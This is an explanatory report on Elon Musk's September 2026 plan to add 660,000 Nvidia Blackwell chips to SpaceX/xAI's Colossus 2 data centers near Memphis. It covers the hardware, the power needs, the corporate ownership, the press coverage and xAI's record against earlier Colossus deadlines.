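# Elon Musk's plan to double the Nvidia chips at xAI's Colossus 2

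## What is Colossus 2, and who owns it?

Colossus 2 is a group of AI data centers on the border between Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok family of models, began building it in early 2025. Since February 2026 xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, so SpaceX now owns the site. In late September 2026 Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 held 550,000 Nvidia chips and could add 660,000 by the end of December.

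### Chips, racks and the network between them

An AI data center is a building full of processors that train and run AI models. In training, the processors go through enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts that data well. In inference, the finished model answers its users. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, usually on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video games, which requires running the same simple calculation on many pixels at once. When Musk counts "chips" at Colossus, he means individual Nvidia GPUs.

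Colossus 2 uses two Nvidia products from the Blackwell generation, the GB200 and the newer GB300. The "G" stands for Grace, a general-purpose processor that Nvidia mounts beside the GPUs to feed them data. Nvidia builds these products into racks, cabinets somewhat taller than a person. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a profile of the Memphis sites, one rack holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 130 kilowatts, about what a hundred American homes use on average. Connections inside the rack are so fast that software can treat the 72 GPUs almost as one large processor. Colossus 1 has many H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation. A rack of H100s holds 64 GPUs in eight separate servers, and the fast connection reaches only the eight GPUs within each server.

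Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so "110,000 GB200" could mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. The power figures show that it means 110,000. At 72 GPUs to a rack, 110,000 GPUs fill about 1,530 racks, which draw about 199 megawatts at 130 kilowatts each. SpaceX gives 210 megawatts for its 110,000 GB200s. If the company were counting modules, the figure would have to be about twice as high.

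One rack is far too small to train a leading model, so engineers put copies of the model on many groups of racks and give each group a different slice of the data. Each group calculates how the model's numbers should change, and all the groups must pool their results before the next step can begin. They repeat this throughout training, so one slow connection can delay the whole cluster. This is the main reason to put tens of thousands of GPUs in one building and connect them with fiber-optic cable. Measured AI reports that every GPU at Colossus 1 has its own 400-gigabit network card. Nvidia's standard design for that network supports up to 100,000 GPUs, and a custom version supports up to 512,000, which is fewer than Colossus 2 already holds. Newer equipment may have raised that limit, but 1.2 million chips at one site would not necessarily all work on one model.

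Inference is much less demanding than training, because a working copy of a model fits on a modest number of GPUs and the copies don't need to exchange results with each other.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Engineers state the power of a data center in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The figure can refer to either IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which is what the whole site draws, including the cooling and the electricity lost on the way to the racks. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an update to the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, calls the ratio of facility power to IT power "power usage effectiveness". At a ratio of 1.2, for example, 1,000 MW of IT power would require a supply of 1,200 MW.

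SpaceX's 210 MW figure for its own chips, however, refers to a third term, "compute power". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers alone. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the same 110,000 chips an IT power of 239 MW, about 14 percent more. The difference presumably comes from network switches, storage and other equipment around the servers. Neither figure includes cooling.

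Counting chips has a similar weakness, since a GB200 does far more work than an H100. Analysts therefore convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI rates the first 110,000 GB200s at 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. Its estimate rose to 556,000 when a second cluster, of 110,000 GB300s, arrived, so it gives both Blackwell products the same weight. The conversion is based on how fast a chip does arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about 2 quadrillion of these operations per second. It ignores memory, so it slightly understates the GB300, which has more memory than the GB200. The unit works better for comparing whole sites than for choosing between two chips.

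### A warehouse, a power plant and five buildings

xAI started with an empty warehouse of about a million square feet at 5420 Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the purchase, which included two adjacent sites, to 7 March 2025. Measured AI has 26 February, and a price of $79.9 million. Perhaps one is the date of the contract and the other that of the transfer. Work had certainly begun before March: Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 28 February, and by the account in The Daily Memphian's *Colossus* contractors were cutting down pines beside the warehouse in late February, when the public did not yet know what it was for.

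Most of the electricity comes from across the state line in Mississippi. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven in mid-2025, installed gas turbines there, and began building power lines to the Memphis site. Rows of Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, stand beside the warehouse to store power and smooth its flow. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for the turbines to get faster approval.

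The warehouse is now called Macrohard. The name began as Musk's joke about Microsoft and then became an actual project. Musk argued that AI should be able to simulate a software company entirely, since such a company makes no physical goods. He promised to put the name on the roof, and Sherwood News spotted the first huge letters in satellite photographs from 11 October 2025. "Macrohard" can mean either the building or the software, and in SpaceX's filing it means the software.

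In December 2025 xAI bought a second large warehouse, almost across the road from the first but in Mississippi. Musk calls it Macroharder, though its lettering reads MACROHARDRR. Three more buildings followed in 2026. Minihard, in Memphis, was built in about five months, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). Gun Range and Spam are both in Southaven, and neither was running when Musk walked the site around the end of October, according to *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026). All four newer buildings are within a mile and a quarter of Macrohard, going by the distances in *xAI*, an entry in Baxtel's directory of data centers.

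| Building | Location | Earlier use of the site | Distance from Macrohard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Logistics warehouse | – |
| Macroharder | 2400 Stateline Road West, Southaven | GXO Logistics warehouse | 0.38 miles |
| Minihard | Memphis | New building | 0.24 miles |
| Gun Range | Southaven | City police and fire training site | 1.23 miles |
| Spam | Southaven | Building of Hormel, the maker of Spam | 0.65 miles |

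The list may grow. Harress writes that the wider Southaven development is expected to include six data centers.

Sources define "Colossus 2" differently. SpaceX applies the name to its data centers in both Memphis and Southaven. Measured AI uses it only for the Tulane Road building, which has about 350,000 GPUs, and calls Macroharder, which has about 200,000, "Colossus 3". The two counts add up to about 550,000, the total Musk gave for Colossus 2 in September. Comparing Measured AI's 350,000 with Musk's total would therefore wrongly suggest that xAI had added 200,000 chips.

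### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is an older data center about eight miles away, in a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis. xAI got its first 100,000 H100s running there in 122 days, and the headline of *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) called it the largest Nvidia GPU supercomputer in the world. The site has since more than doubled. In the September 2026 post, Musk said it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s, a total of 230,000 chips, according to *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍* (卜), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Counting each H100 and H200 as one and each GB200 as 2.5 gives about 275,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 276,000 in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 therefore matched all of Colossus 1 in H100-equivalents, with less than half as many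 GPUs and about 100 MW less IT power.

Measured AI describes the Colossus sites as one computer, but this is doubtful for Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble with signal delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centers, and with mismatched chips. Distance accounts for some of the delay. Light in a glass fiber takes about 65 microseconds to travel eight miles, compared with 3 microseconds from Macrohard to Macroharder, and a training run incurs this delay at every exchange of data. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Colossus 2 buildings are close enough together to avoid most of the distance problem, and xAI has avoided mixing chip generations there by using only Blackwell chips.

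### xAI, SpaceX and SpaceXAI

Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, acquired X, formerly Twitter, effective 28 March 2025. His company SpaceX then acquired xAI, effective 2 February 2026. Both acquisition dates come from SpaceX's S-1 filing. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, citing people familiar with it.

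Because Musk controlled all these companies, SpaceX accounts for the mergers as deals between businesses under common control. It has therefore revised its past results to include xAI and X, so its 2025 figures can contain money that xAI spent before SpaceX owned it.

SpaceX became a public company four months after it took over xAI. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 under the symbol SPCX, and the offering closed three days later, having raised about $86 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Securities law requires a company selling shares to put its claims in a filing, whereas a private xAI could leave the public to piece together chip counts from Musk's posts and satellite pictures.

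According to Measured AI, xAI owns the Memphis buildings through CTC Property LLC and the Southaven properties through MZX Tech LLC, both wholly owned subsidiaries. A joint venture between xAI and the turbine company Solaris Energy Infrastructure owns part of the turbine fleet, and an investment fund bought some of the GB200s to lease to xAI. SpaceX still keeps those chips on its own balance sheet and treats the leases as borrowing. Epoch AI also lists the chips at Colossus 2 as the company's own, although outside customers use many of them.

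xAI survives within SpaceX as a subsidiary, X.AI Holdings LLC, and SpaceX's filing still calls it xAI. The newer name for the business is SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI uses, as does Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Other journalists have kept using xAI, including 卜 in September 2026. The name may change again. By October SpaceX was reporting revenue under the heading "Super Intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), and in early November ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) used "SpaceXAI/SpaceXSI".

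## What did Musk announce, and does it amount to a doubling?

In a post on X on Thursday 24 September 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. He said another 220,000 GB300s would come into use the following week, 220,000 more in November and, if the company got lucky, a final 220,000 in late December. All three batches would increase the number of chips at the site by 120 percent. The first two would increase it by only 80 percent, so the doubling depends on the last batch, which Musk was least sure of.

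The fullest account of the post is 央广网's *马斯克放下豪言：SpaceX数据中心项目GPU数量到年底将翻一倍！* (2026), a story by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe on China National Radio's website. 卜 gives the same numbers but dates the post to 25 September. The correct date is the 24th, at least in Memphis. iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска с энергопотреблением свыше 1 ГВт* (2026), published on a Russian technology site, reported Musk's chip counts at 7:31 a.m. Moscow time on the 25th, which was 11:31 p.m. on the 24th in Memphis.

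### How firm was each number?

Musk described only the 550,000 chips as already there, and reports differ on their status. 卜 writes that xAI had deployed them. 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a story on the Chinese portal ifeng, reports that they are running. A deployed chip isn't necessarily running, since it can be installed in a finished rack but still lack power, cooling or network cables.

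An outside estimate from the week before supports most of Musk's count. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, an article on an investor site, reports Epoch AI's figures for the whole Memphis campus as 670,000 AI chips and 1.29 gigawatts of IT power. Subtracting the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 leaves 440,000 for Colossus 2, which is 110,000 fewer than Musk's number. Epoch AI had apparently counted four groups of 110,000 chips by mid-September, one fewer than Musk. The power figure is consistent with four groups. Epoch AI puts the first group at 239 MW, so four would draw about 960 MW, and Colossus 1 adds roughly 340 MW, for a total of about 1.3 gigawatts. The fifth group may have been new, or installed but not yet running, or Epoch AI's data may have lagged.

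TweakTown's *Elon Musk* had earlier reported 550,000 GB200s and GB300s as "coming soon" to Colossus 2, alongside 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. In September 2026 Musk said both totals were in place. The 660,000 chips are therefore part of a second plan, which he announced when he reported the first one complete.

The first new batch had the most definite plan, with a date within days and a building to go into. iXBT reports that Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla investor with a large following on X, wrote that the 220,000 chips would go into Minihard, which packs its equipment much more densely than the two buildings before it. According to Merritt, SpaceX would *begin* to bring the batch into service in that first week, whereas iXBT reports Musk as saying that all 220,000 chips should be fully working. Switching on one row of racks would be enough to meet Merritt's description, but Musk's requires about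 3,060 racks to be powered, cooled and connected.

The November batch had a target month but no specific date, and Merritt named no building for it. The December batch also depended on luck. الاقتصادية's *إيلون ماسك يضاعف رقائق "إنفيديا" في "كولوسوس 2" بنهاية 2026* (2026), a report in a Saudi business daily, quotes the remark about luck as Musk's own words. He seems to have meant it, because he also wrote that day that bringing large computing centers online quickly is extremely difficult, though he added that SpaceX had shown outstanding ability at it. The November and December batches together come to about 6,100 racks. Because the December batch is due late in the month, a delay of a week or two would push it into 2027.

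### Why everything comes in multiples of 110,000

Readers noticed that all the numbers are multiples of 110,000, and Musk explained why in a follow-up post. According to iXBT's report of the post, the central switch, which passes data between the racks, can take only a limited number of fiber-optic cables. Every GPU needs a path through that switch, and its sockets are full at about 110,000 GPUs. Adding more chips requires another central switch, and buying one for a few thousand chips makes little sense, so xAI builds in whole clusters of 110,000.

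Colossus 2 had five clusters in September, one of GB200s and four of GB300s, and each new batch adds two more. Whether the site is a single computer depends partly on how the clusters are connected. If each cluster has its own central switch, training a model on several of them requires sending data over the links between the switches, and Musk's explanation doesn't include the capacity of those links.

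| Stage | Clusters | Chips at Colossus 2 | Rise since September | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place on 24 September | 5 | 550,000 | – | 1.39 million |
| With the first batch | 7 | 770,000 | 40% | 1.95 million |
| With the November batch | 9 | 990,000 | 80% | 2.50 million |
| With the December batch | 11 | 1,210,000 | 120% | 3.06 million |

To double from five clusters, Colossus 2 needs ten, or 1.1 million chips. The first two batches would bring it to nine clusters, and the third, due in December, would bring it to eleven. Half of the December batch would therefore be enough, which makes "double by the end of the year" a slightly easier target than adding the full 660,000 chips. If xAI delivers only what Musk scheduled without a condition, Colossus 2 will end the year at 1.8 times its September size.

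### The total of 1.44 million

A larger total appeared the next day in the headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), on the hardware site Tom's Hardware. According to the headline, the company is nearing 1.44 million GPUs in operation. This is evidently the sum of the 1.21 million planned for Colossus 2 and the 230,000 at Colossus 1.

Both totals are correct, but whether the number of chips doubles depends on which one is used. The two sites together had 780,000 chips in September. Adding 660,000 is an 85 percent increase, so the combined number does not double even if the December batch arrives in full. It is a mistake to calculate a 160 percent increase from 550,000 to 1.44 million, because only the second number includes Colossus 1.

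The choice between counting both sites and counting only Colossus 2 also matters for an older goal that several reports mentioned, xAI's stated plan to have a million GPUs in Memphis by 2026. A heading in الاقتصادية described Colossus 2 as approaching that number. The first new batch brings the total across both sites to exactly 1,000,000, but Colossus 2 alone would still be 10,000 chips short after two batches, so reaching the goal there again depends on December.

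### From chips to computing capacity

Epoch AI counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the full 1.21 million chips come to about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, up from 1.4 million in September. Because Epoch AI gives the GB200 and the GB300 the same weight, the percentages for Colossus 2 are the same whether measured in chips or H100-equivalents. If anything, they slightly understate the change, since all the new chips are GB300s and the conversion ignores their extra memory.

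Whether the plan doubles the two sites' combined capacity depends on the unit. If all three batches arrive, the number of chips will rise by only 85 percent, but computing power will rise from 1.67 million to 3.33 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly double. Both totals include the older chips at Colossus 1, which come to only about 276,000 H100-equivalents. "Double" is therefore defensible for the whole Memphis operation if it refers to computing power.

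At 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for each H100, 3.06 million H100-equivalents could perform at most about 6 sextillion (6 followed by 21 zeros) a second. They would reach that rate only if no chip ever waited for data. TweakTown reports that Musk's longer-term goal was to have 50 million H100-equivalents online within five years. Colossus 2 at its full 1.21 million chips would supply only about 6 percent of that.

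### How the press reported it

The reports largely agree on the quantities and differ mostly in how certain they sound. الاقتصادية wrote that Colossus 2 *may* more than double its chips, and called the post Musk's most detailed timetable so far for the expansion. 卜 also said in its headline that the number may double, and made the December batch conditional. The Turkish business daily Dünya made the total conditional, reporting that Colossus 2 will reach 1.21 million chips if the schedule holds (Oral, 2026, *Musk yapay zekâ yarışında çip ordusu kuruyor*).

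Headlines elsewhere were firmer. Rahmoune (2026) wrote for the French site Clubic that the supercomputer was on course to double, under the headline *IA : Elon Musk l'annonce, le supercalculateur Colossus 2 devrait doubler*. Gerke announced 660,000 new GPUs by the end of the year in a headline for the German site Hardwareluxx, *660.000 neue GPUs bis Jahresende*, which included no condition. Morales's headline for Tom's Hardware had none either. 央广网 announced in its headline that the number of chips would double, but included the remark about luck a few lines down.

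By 27 September, the schedule had also changed in news coverage. 凤凰网 reported that the first batch would arrive "this weekend", though it published the story on a Sunday evening and Musk had said the following week. It moved the second batch to the end of November and expected the third by the end of December, without mentioning luck. Its opening also described a plan to bring 660,000 GPUs online at Colossus 2 for an overall deployment of "more than 500,000", a total smaller than the addition. The report made the plan sound firmer than Musk had and left the site's planned size unclear.

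Merritt's comments, which spread along with the post, seem to count at least some of the planned chips as if they were already running. As iXBT quotes him, Merritt wrote that the company had spent more than $100 billion on GPUs and brought them all online in record time, with more than 2 gigawatts of computing power. But he valued each batch of 220,000 chips at a little over $15 billion, or about $68,000 a chip. At that price, the 780,000 chips in place at the two sites would cost about $53 billion, and the actual figure would be lower because some are cheaper H100s. Only the full 1.44 million would cost about $100 billion. Heffernan reports a similar figure for what was already in place in mid-September, when Epoch AI's model put the capital in the Memphis campus at $48.7 billion. The 2 gigawatts also look too high for September, since Epoch AI put IT power at 1.29 gigawatts a week earlier.

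SpaceX's shares rose 0.8 percent before the market opened on Friday, which 央广网 linked to a series of announcements that included the chip plan. The shares had lost 4.4 percent over the week and were more than 8 percent lower than at the June offering. Friday's rise was too small to show what shareholders thought of the plan.

Few of these reports discussed whether there would be enough electricity. Neither 卜 nor 凤凰网 mentions power at all, and 央广网 gives only Merritt's figure of 2 gigawatts, to show how impressive the site is. An iXBT headline gave the site's consumption as more than 1 gigawatt, and a companion article on the same site reported that SpaceX would install Megapacks with a capacity of 3.3 gigawatt-hours. Batteries can carry a site through short gaps in supply, but they need another source of power to charge them. Morales's headline linked the chips to such a source, reporting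 that the company was building a 1.2-gigawatt plant "to bring systems fully online". If that is right, SpaceX could install all 660,000 chips on time and still lack the power to run them all at once.

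## Have earlier Colossus promises been kept on time?

xAI has missed most of its target dates for Colossus, though usually by only a few months. It met the first promise, made in May 2024, about a year early. Most of the later ones slipped by one to five months, and one is on course to be ten months late. Musk has also twice said a milestone had been reached when outside evidence indicated it was still weeks or months away.

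| Promise | Made | Date promised | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in one computer | May 2024 | Fall 2025 | September 2024 | About a year early |
| Colossus 1 doubled to 200,000 chips | 2 September 2024 | "In a few months" | February 2025 | About two months, if "a few" means three or four |
| At least a million GPUs in Memphis | 4 December 2024 | Within two years | About 670,000 at both sites by August 2026 | Deadline still ahead in August |
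| A gigawatt site near Memphis | May 2025 | In six to nine months | Between April and mid-June 2026 | Two to four months |
| First of 550,000 Blackwell chips start up | July 2025 | "In a few weeks" | First 110,000 running by 19 October 2025 | One to two months |
| Colossus 2 running as a gigawatt cluster | 17 January 2026 | Already reached | Between April and mid-June 2026 | Three to five months |
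| Colossus 2 at 1.5 GW | 17 January 2026 | April 2026 | 946 MW of IT power in August 2026 | At least four months, probably about ten |

The outcome dates for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI, and most are the dates of satellite pictures. A picture shows only that the equipment was there by that day, so xAI may have installed it some weeks earlier.

### Colossus 1

Musk told investors in May 2024 that he wanted 100,000 H100s working as a single computer by the fall of 2025, and that he would take personal responsibility for delivering it on time, according to The Information. On 2 September 2024 he announced that the cluster was online, 122 days "from start to finish", which implies a start on 3 May. Epoch AI dates the first visible construction, a new road on the site, to 24 April, so Musk's count is only about nine days short.

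People in the industry doubted that all the chips were running. Semafor cites a report from that September that Musk might be overstating how many GPUs worked together, because nobody had yet networked 100,000. Semafor's own sources said that xAI first had all 100,000 online at once late in the month. The announcement was therefore about three weeks premature, a minor discrepancy for a project that was a year ahead of schedule.

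In the same post, Musk promised that Colossus would double to 200,000 chips in a few months, including 50,000 H200s. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company doubled the site in 92 days. But the timeline on the same page shows it reaching 200,000 chips in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. That is 154 days beyond the first 122. Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February, 168 days after Musk's post. The 92 days presumably start when work on the second half began. Five and a half months is long for "a few", but xAI did deliver the promised number of chips.

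Another 30,000 chips, the GB200s, followed in July 2025. By mid-September, crews had removed some of the chillers while they added large cooling towers, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity by about a quarter. Epoch AI restored its earlier estimate in November, when xAI expected a third substation to start supplying the building.

### A million GPUs

xAI's Brent Mayo announced the million-GPU goal at a business lunch in Memphis on 4 December 2024. A press release from the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, promised "a minimum of one million" GPUs and described the expansion as already underway, but gave no completion date. *Elon Musk's xAI poised to invest billions of dollars in Memphis supercomputer* (Surrett, 2024) reported that Mayo said the expansion would take place over the next two years, which makes it due by about December 2026.

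The plan was ambitious because, according to Fortune (2025), the local utility was still working to meet xAI's first requests for power when the company announced the expansion.

xAI set a deadline of its own in xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis*, a web page that promised a million GPUs "by 2026". Read strictly, that means before the year began, and xAI missed it by a wide margin. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 come to 340,000 chips, 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 110,000 at Colossus 2. If "by 2026" means by the end of that year, xAI had about two thirds of the million in August, with four months to go.

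The planned location also changed. The web page refers to "this facility", meaning Colossus, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI massively expands the world's largest AI supercomputer* described a tenfold expansion of the existing site. Colossus 1 stopped at 230,000 chips. Within about three months of the announcement, xAI was buying the warehouse on Tulane Road, and nearly all the growth since has been there and across the state line.

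xAI gave a similar-sounding number in January 2026, when it announced a $20 billion funding round and wrote that it had ended 2025 with "over one million H100 GPU equivalents" at the two sites. This looks too high even as a claim about computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates add up to about 554,000 H100-equivalents at that date. The chips then running would add up to a million only if each Blackwell chip counted as nearly six H100s, and Epoch AI counts each as 2.5. xAI may have used a more generous conversion or included chips it had received but could not yet run.

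### The first 550,000 chips at Colossus 2

In May 2025 Musk told CNBC that xAI was planning a gigawatt-size facility outside Memphis and would complete it in six to nine months, according to a copy of the story on Newsio. The deadline therefore fell between November 2025 and February 2026.

Two months later, in a July post that TweakTown quotes, Musk said "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" for Colossus 2 would "start going online in a few weeks". He gave a time only for the start, but TweakTown reported that Colossus 2 would be online in the coming weeks with a total of 550,000 chips.

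The start seems to have come a month or two late. Some racks were already in the building in July, and by 22 August Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers outside, enough to cool about 110,000 GB200s. Electricity took longer, and on 8 September, according to Epoch AI, the gas turbines in Southaven were in place but not fully connected. Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven turbines operating on 16 September, so some chips could have been running by then, about eight weeks after Musk's post. By 19 October the batteries looked complete and the turbines connected, and Epoch AI takes this as the point when the first 110,000 chips were online.

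Musk had set no date for the rest. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 440,000 chips by June 2026, and Musk reported the full 550,000 that September, fourteen months after the original post.

### The gigawatt dispute of January 2026

On 17 January 2026 Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2, the world's first gigawatt training cluster by his account, was "now operational". He added that it would be upgraded to 1.5 GW in April. Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, reported both statements as fact.

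Epoch AI responded on the Monday, using a satellite picture to estimate the site's cooling capacity at about 350 MW. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot has to slow down or switch off, so cooling limits how much power a data center can use for long. Epoch AI concluded that Colossus 2 could not run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power even in winter, when cold air makes the coolers more effective. It expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, called Musk's announcement premature, "to put it mildly".

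Epoch AI puts the first 110,000 chips at 239 MW. At that rate, 350 MW of cooling would be enough for about 160,000 chips, or the first cluster and perhaps part of a second. Epoch AI's current timeline lists only the first cluster for January.

Epoch AI says in a note on its method that when it estimates cooling capacity from pictures, the real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on fan speed. Even double the 350 MW estimate would be 700 MW, well below a gigawatt. In the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity, its estimates were almost exact.

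The best evidence against Musk's claim is his own company's filing of 1 June 2026, in which SpaceX told investors that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively" provided about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 300 MW of that, so Colossus 2 had about 700 MW, four and a half months after Musk said it had reached a full gigawatt. SpaceX still calls xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" in the filing, but apparently reaches the gigawatt by adding together two sites eight miles apart.

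The word "operational" doesn't fit a site that only had a gigawatt's worth of chips on order, or buildings designed to take that much power, though Musk might have meant one of these.

Epoch AI's forecast was much more accurate. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 490 MW of IT power on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. Cooling and electrical losses would bring the June figure above 1 GW for the whole site, which is the measure Epoch AI uses for its gigawatt milestone. The site must have passed 1 GW between those dates, and May is a reasonable guess. The electricity supply is consistent with that timing. Cleanview, which tracks data centers and their power plants, estimates that the turbines at Southaven had a capacity of about 1.3 GW by mid-May.

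Musk said Colossus 2 would reach 1.5 GW in April 2026, but the site had about a third of that in IT power at the start of the month. Epoch AI's August update projected that it would reach 1,531 MW in late February 2027, ten months after Musk's date.

### The phases in SpaceX's filing

SpaceX's filing divides the growth of Colossus 2 into three phases and lists the chips and power for each. It gives construction times for two of the phases but no calendar dates. Epoch AI supplies the dates by matching the phases to satellite pictures.

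| Phase | Chips | Compute power, according to SpaceX | Construction time, according to SpaceX | Online by, according to Epoch AI | IT power of the whole site, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 91 days | 19 October 2025 | 239 MW |
| Second | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days | 6 April 2026 | 490 MW |
| Third | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | – | 15 June 2026 | 946 MW |

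The two sets of figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took the chip counts from SpaceX. Epoch AI added the dates and checked whether the site had enough equipment to run the chips. On 1 June, SpaceX still said it expected to complete the third phase. For that phase, Epoch AI found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW, and concluded that xAI had finished the expansion in time.

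SpaceX's construction times are harder to accept. In its filing, SpaceX compares 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2 with 122 days for Colossus 1 and calls the newer site "even faster". But land clearing at Colossus 2 began on 28 February 2025, 233 days before the October picture. Even if the whole cluster had been running on 8 September, when the turbines were not fully connected, it would have taken 192 days. The 91 days must start well into the project, perhaps when the building was ready for racks, whereas the 122 days for Colossus 1 cover nearly everything. Measured from the first construction work at each site, Colossus 2 took longer. It was also a bigger job, with 60 percent more compute power and a power plant to set up in another state.

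The 64 days for the second cluster raise the same problem. They seem to count from the first cluster, which would put the second online shortly before Christmas 2025. But Epoch AI found no sign of the second cluster in mid-January and dates it to April, 169 days after the first. The two accounts could both be right if installation took 64 days and started around the beginning of February.

### Late by Musk's dates, early by everyone else's

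Even at 233 days, xAI was unusually quick. Ontiveros and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that the company had gone from nothing to about 200 MW of cooling in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to reach the same stage on their joint project. This comparison stops at cooling, before the chips are running, and the last steps took xAI until the autumn. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW of IT power about fifteen and a half months after the first land clearing, roughly the time that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed for their first 200 MW.

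Rougher comparisons also suggest that xAI builds quickly. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the usual time for a site like Colossus 1 at three years, according to The Decoder, but he has a reason to praise xAI because Nvidia sells it chips. The two-year benchmark also makes xAI look better than a like-for-like comparison would, because xAI started both Colossus sites in existing buildings and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. However, those choices are a large part of why xAI is fast, and other companies could have made them too.

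So a missed date at Colossus doesn't mean the project is in trouble. In January 2026, xAI was still months away from Musk's gigawatt, but Epoch AI expected it to get there before Amazon or OpenAI. xAI's construction record is more useful than its missed dates for estimating how much computing power it will have next year, but the missed dates matter more for judging whether 660,000 chips will be running by New Year's Eve.

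The September plan also requires xAI to add chips faster than it has so far. By Epoch AI's dates, its fastest expansion added 220,000 chips in the 70 days between 6 April and 15 June 2026. Musk's schedule has three times as many arriving in 98 days, a little over twice the daily rate. That may be possible, since crews can fit out several buildings at once and much of the work for the autumn batches must have started long before the post. But Epoch AI's August projection, converted back into chips, is about 720,000 at Colossus 2 by late February 2027. Under Musk's schedule, Colossus 2 would pass that number with the first batch alone, in early October. If the December batch slips by three to five months, as the gigawatt did, it will arrive between late March and late May 2027.

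## How much electricity would 1.2 million chips need?

With all 1.21 million chips running at full power, Colossus 2 would need about 2.6 GW for its computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses would raise the site's total to between 3.1 and 3.6 GW. The 550,000 chips of September 2026 need less than half as much.

### From one chip to a full site

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its share filing, gives power figures that work out to 1.91 kilowatts per GB200 in the first cluster (210 MW for 110,000 chips) and exactly 2 kilowatts per GB300 in the second. The GPU in a GB300 uses at most 1.4 kilowatts of this, according to Lockwood, whose website catalogs AI hardware. Most of the rest goes to the Grace processors, the switches inside the rack and the power supplies.

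Lenovo's figures support SpaceX's figure of 2 kilowatts per chip. Lenovo rates its 72-GPU GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts in normal heavy use and up to 155 at peak, or 1.88 to 2.15 kilowatts per chip.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent for the storage, network switches and other equipment around the racks. The ratio comes from expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack. The three phases in SpaceX's filing total 830 MW, and adding 14 percent gives the 946 MW that Epoch AI reports for June 2026. That is 2.15 kW for each of the 440,000 chips.

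At 2.15 kilowatts per chip, each new batch of 220,000 chips needs about 470 MW of IT power. All 660,000 new chips need 1.4 GW, and the full 1.21 million need 2.6 GW.

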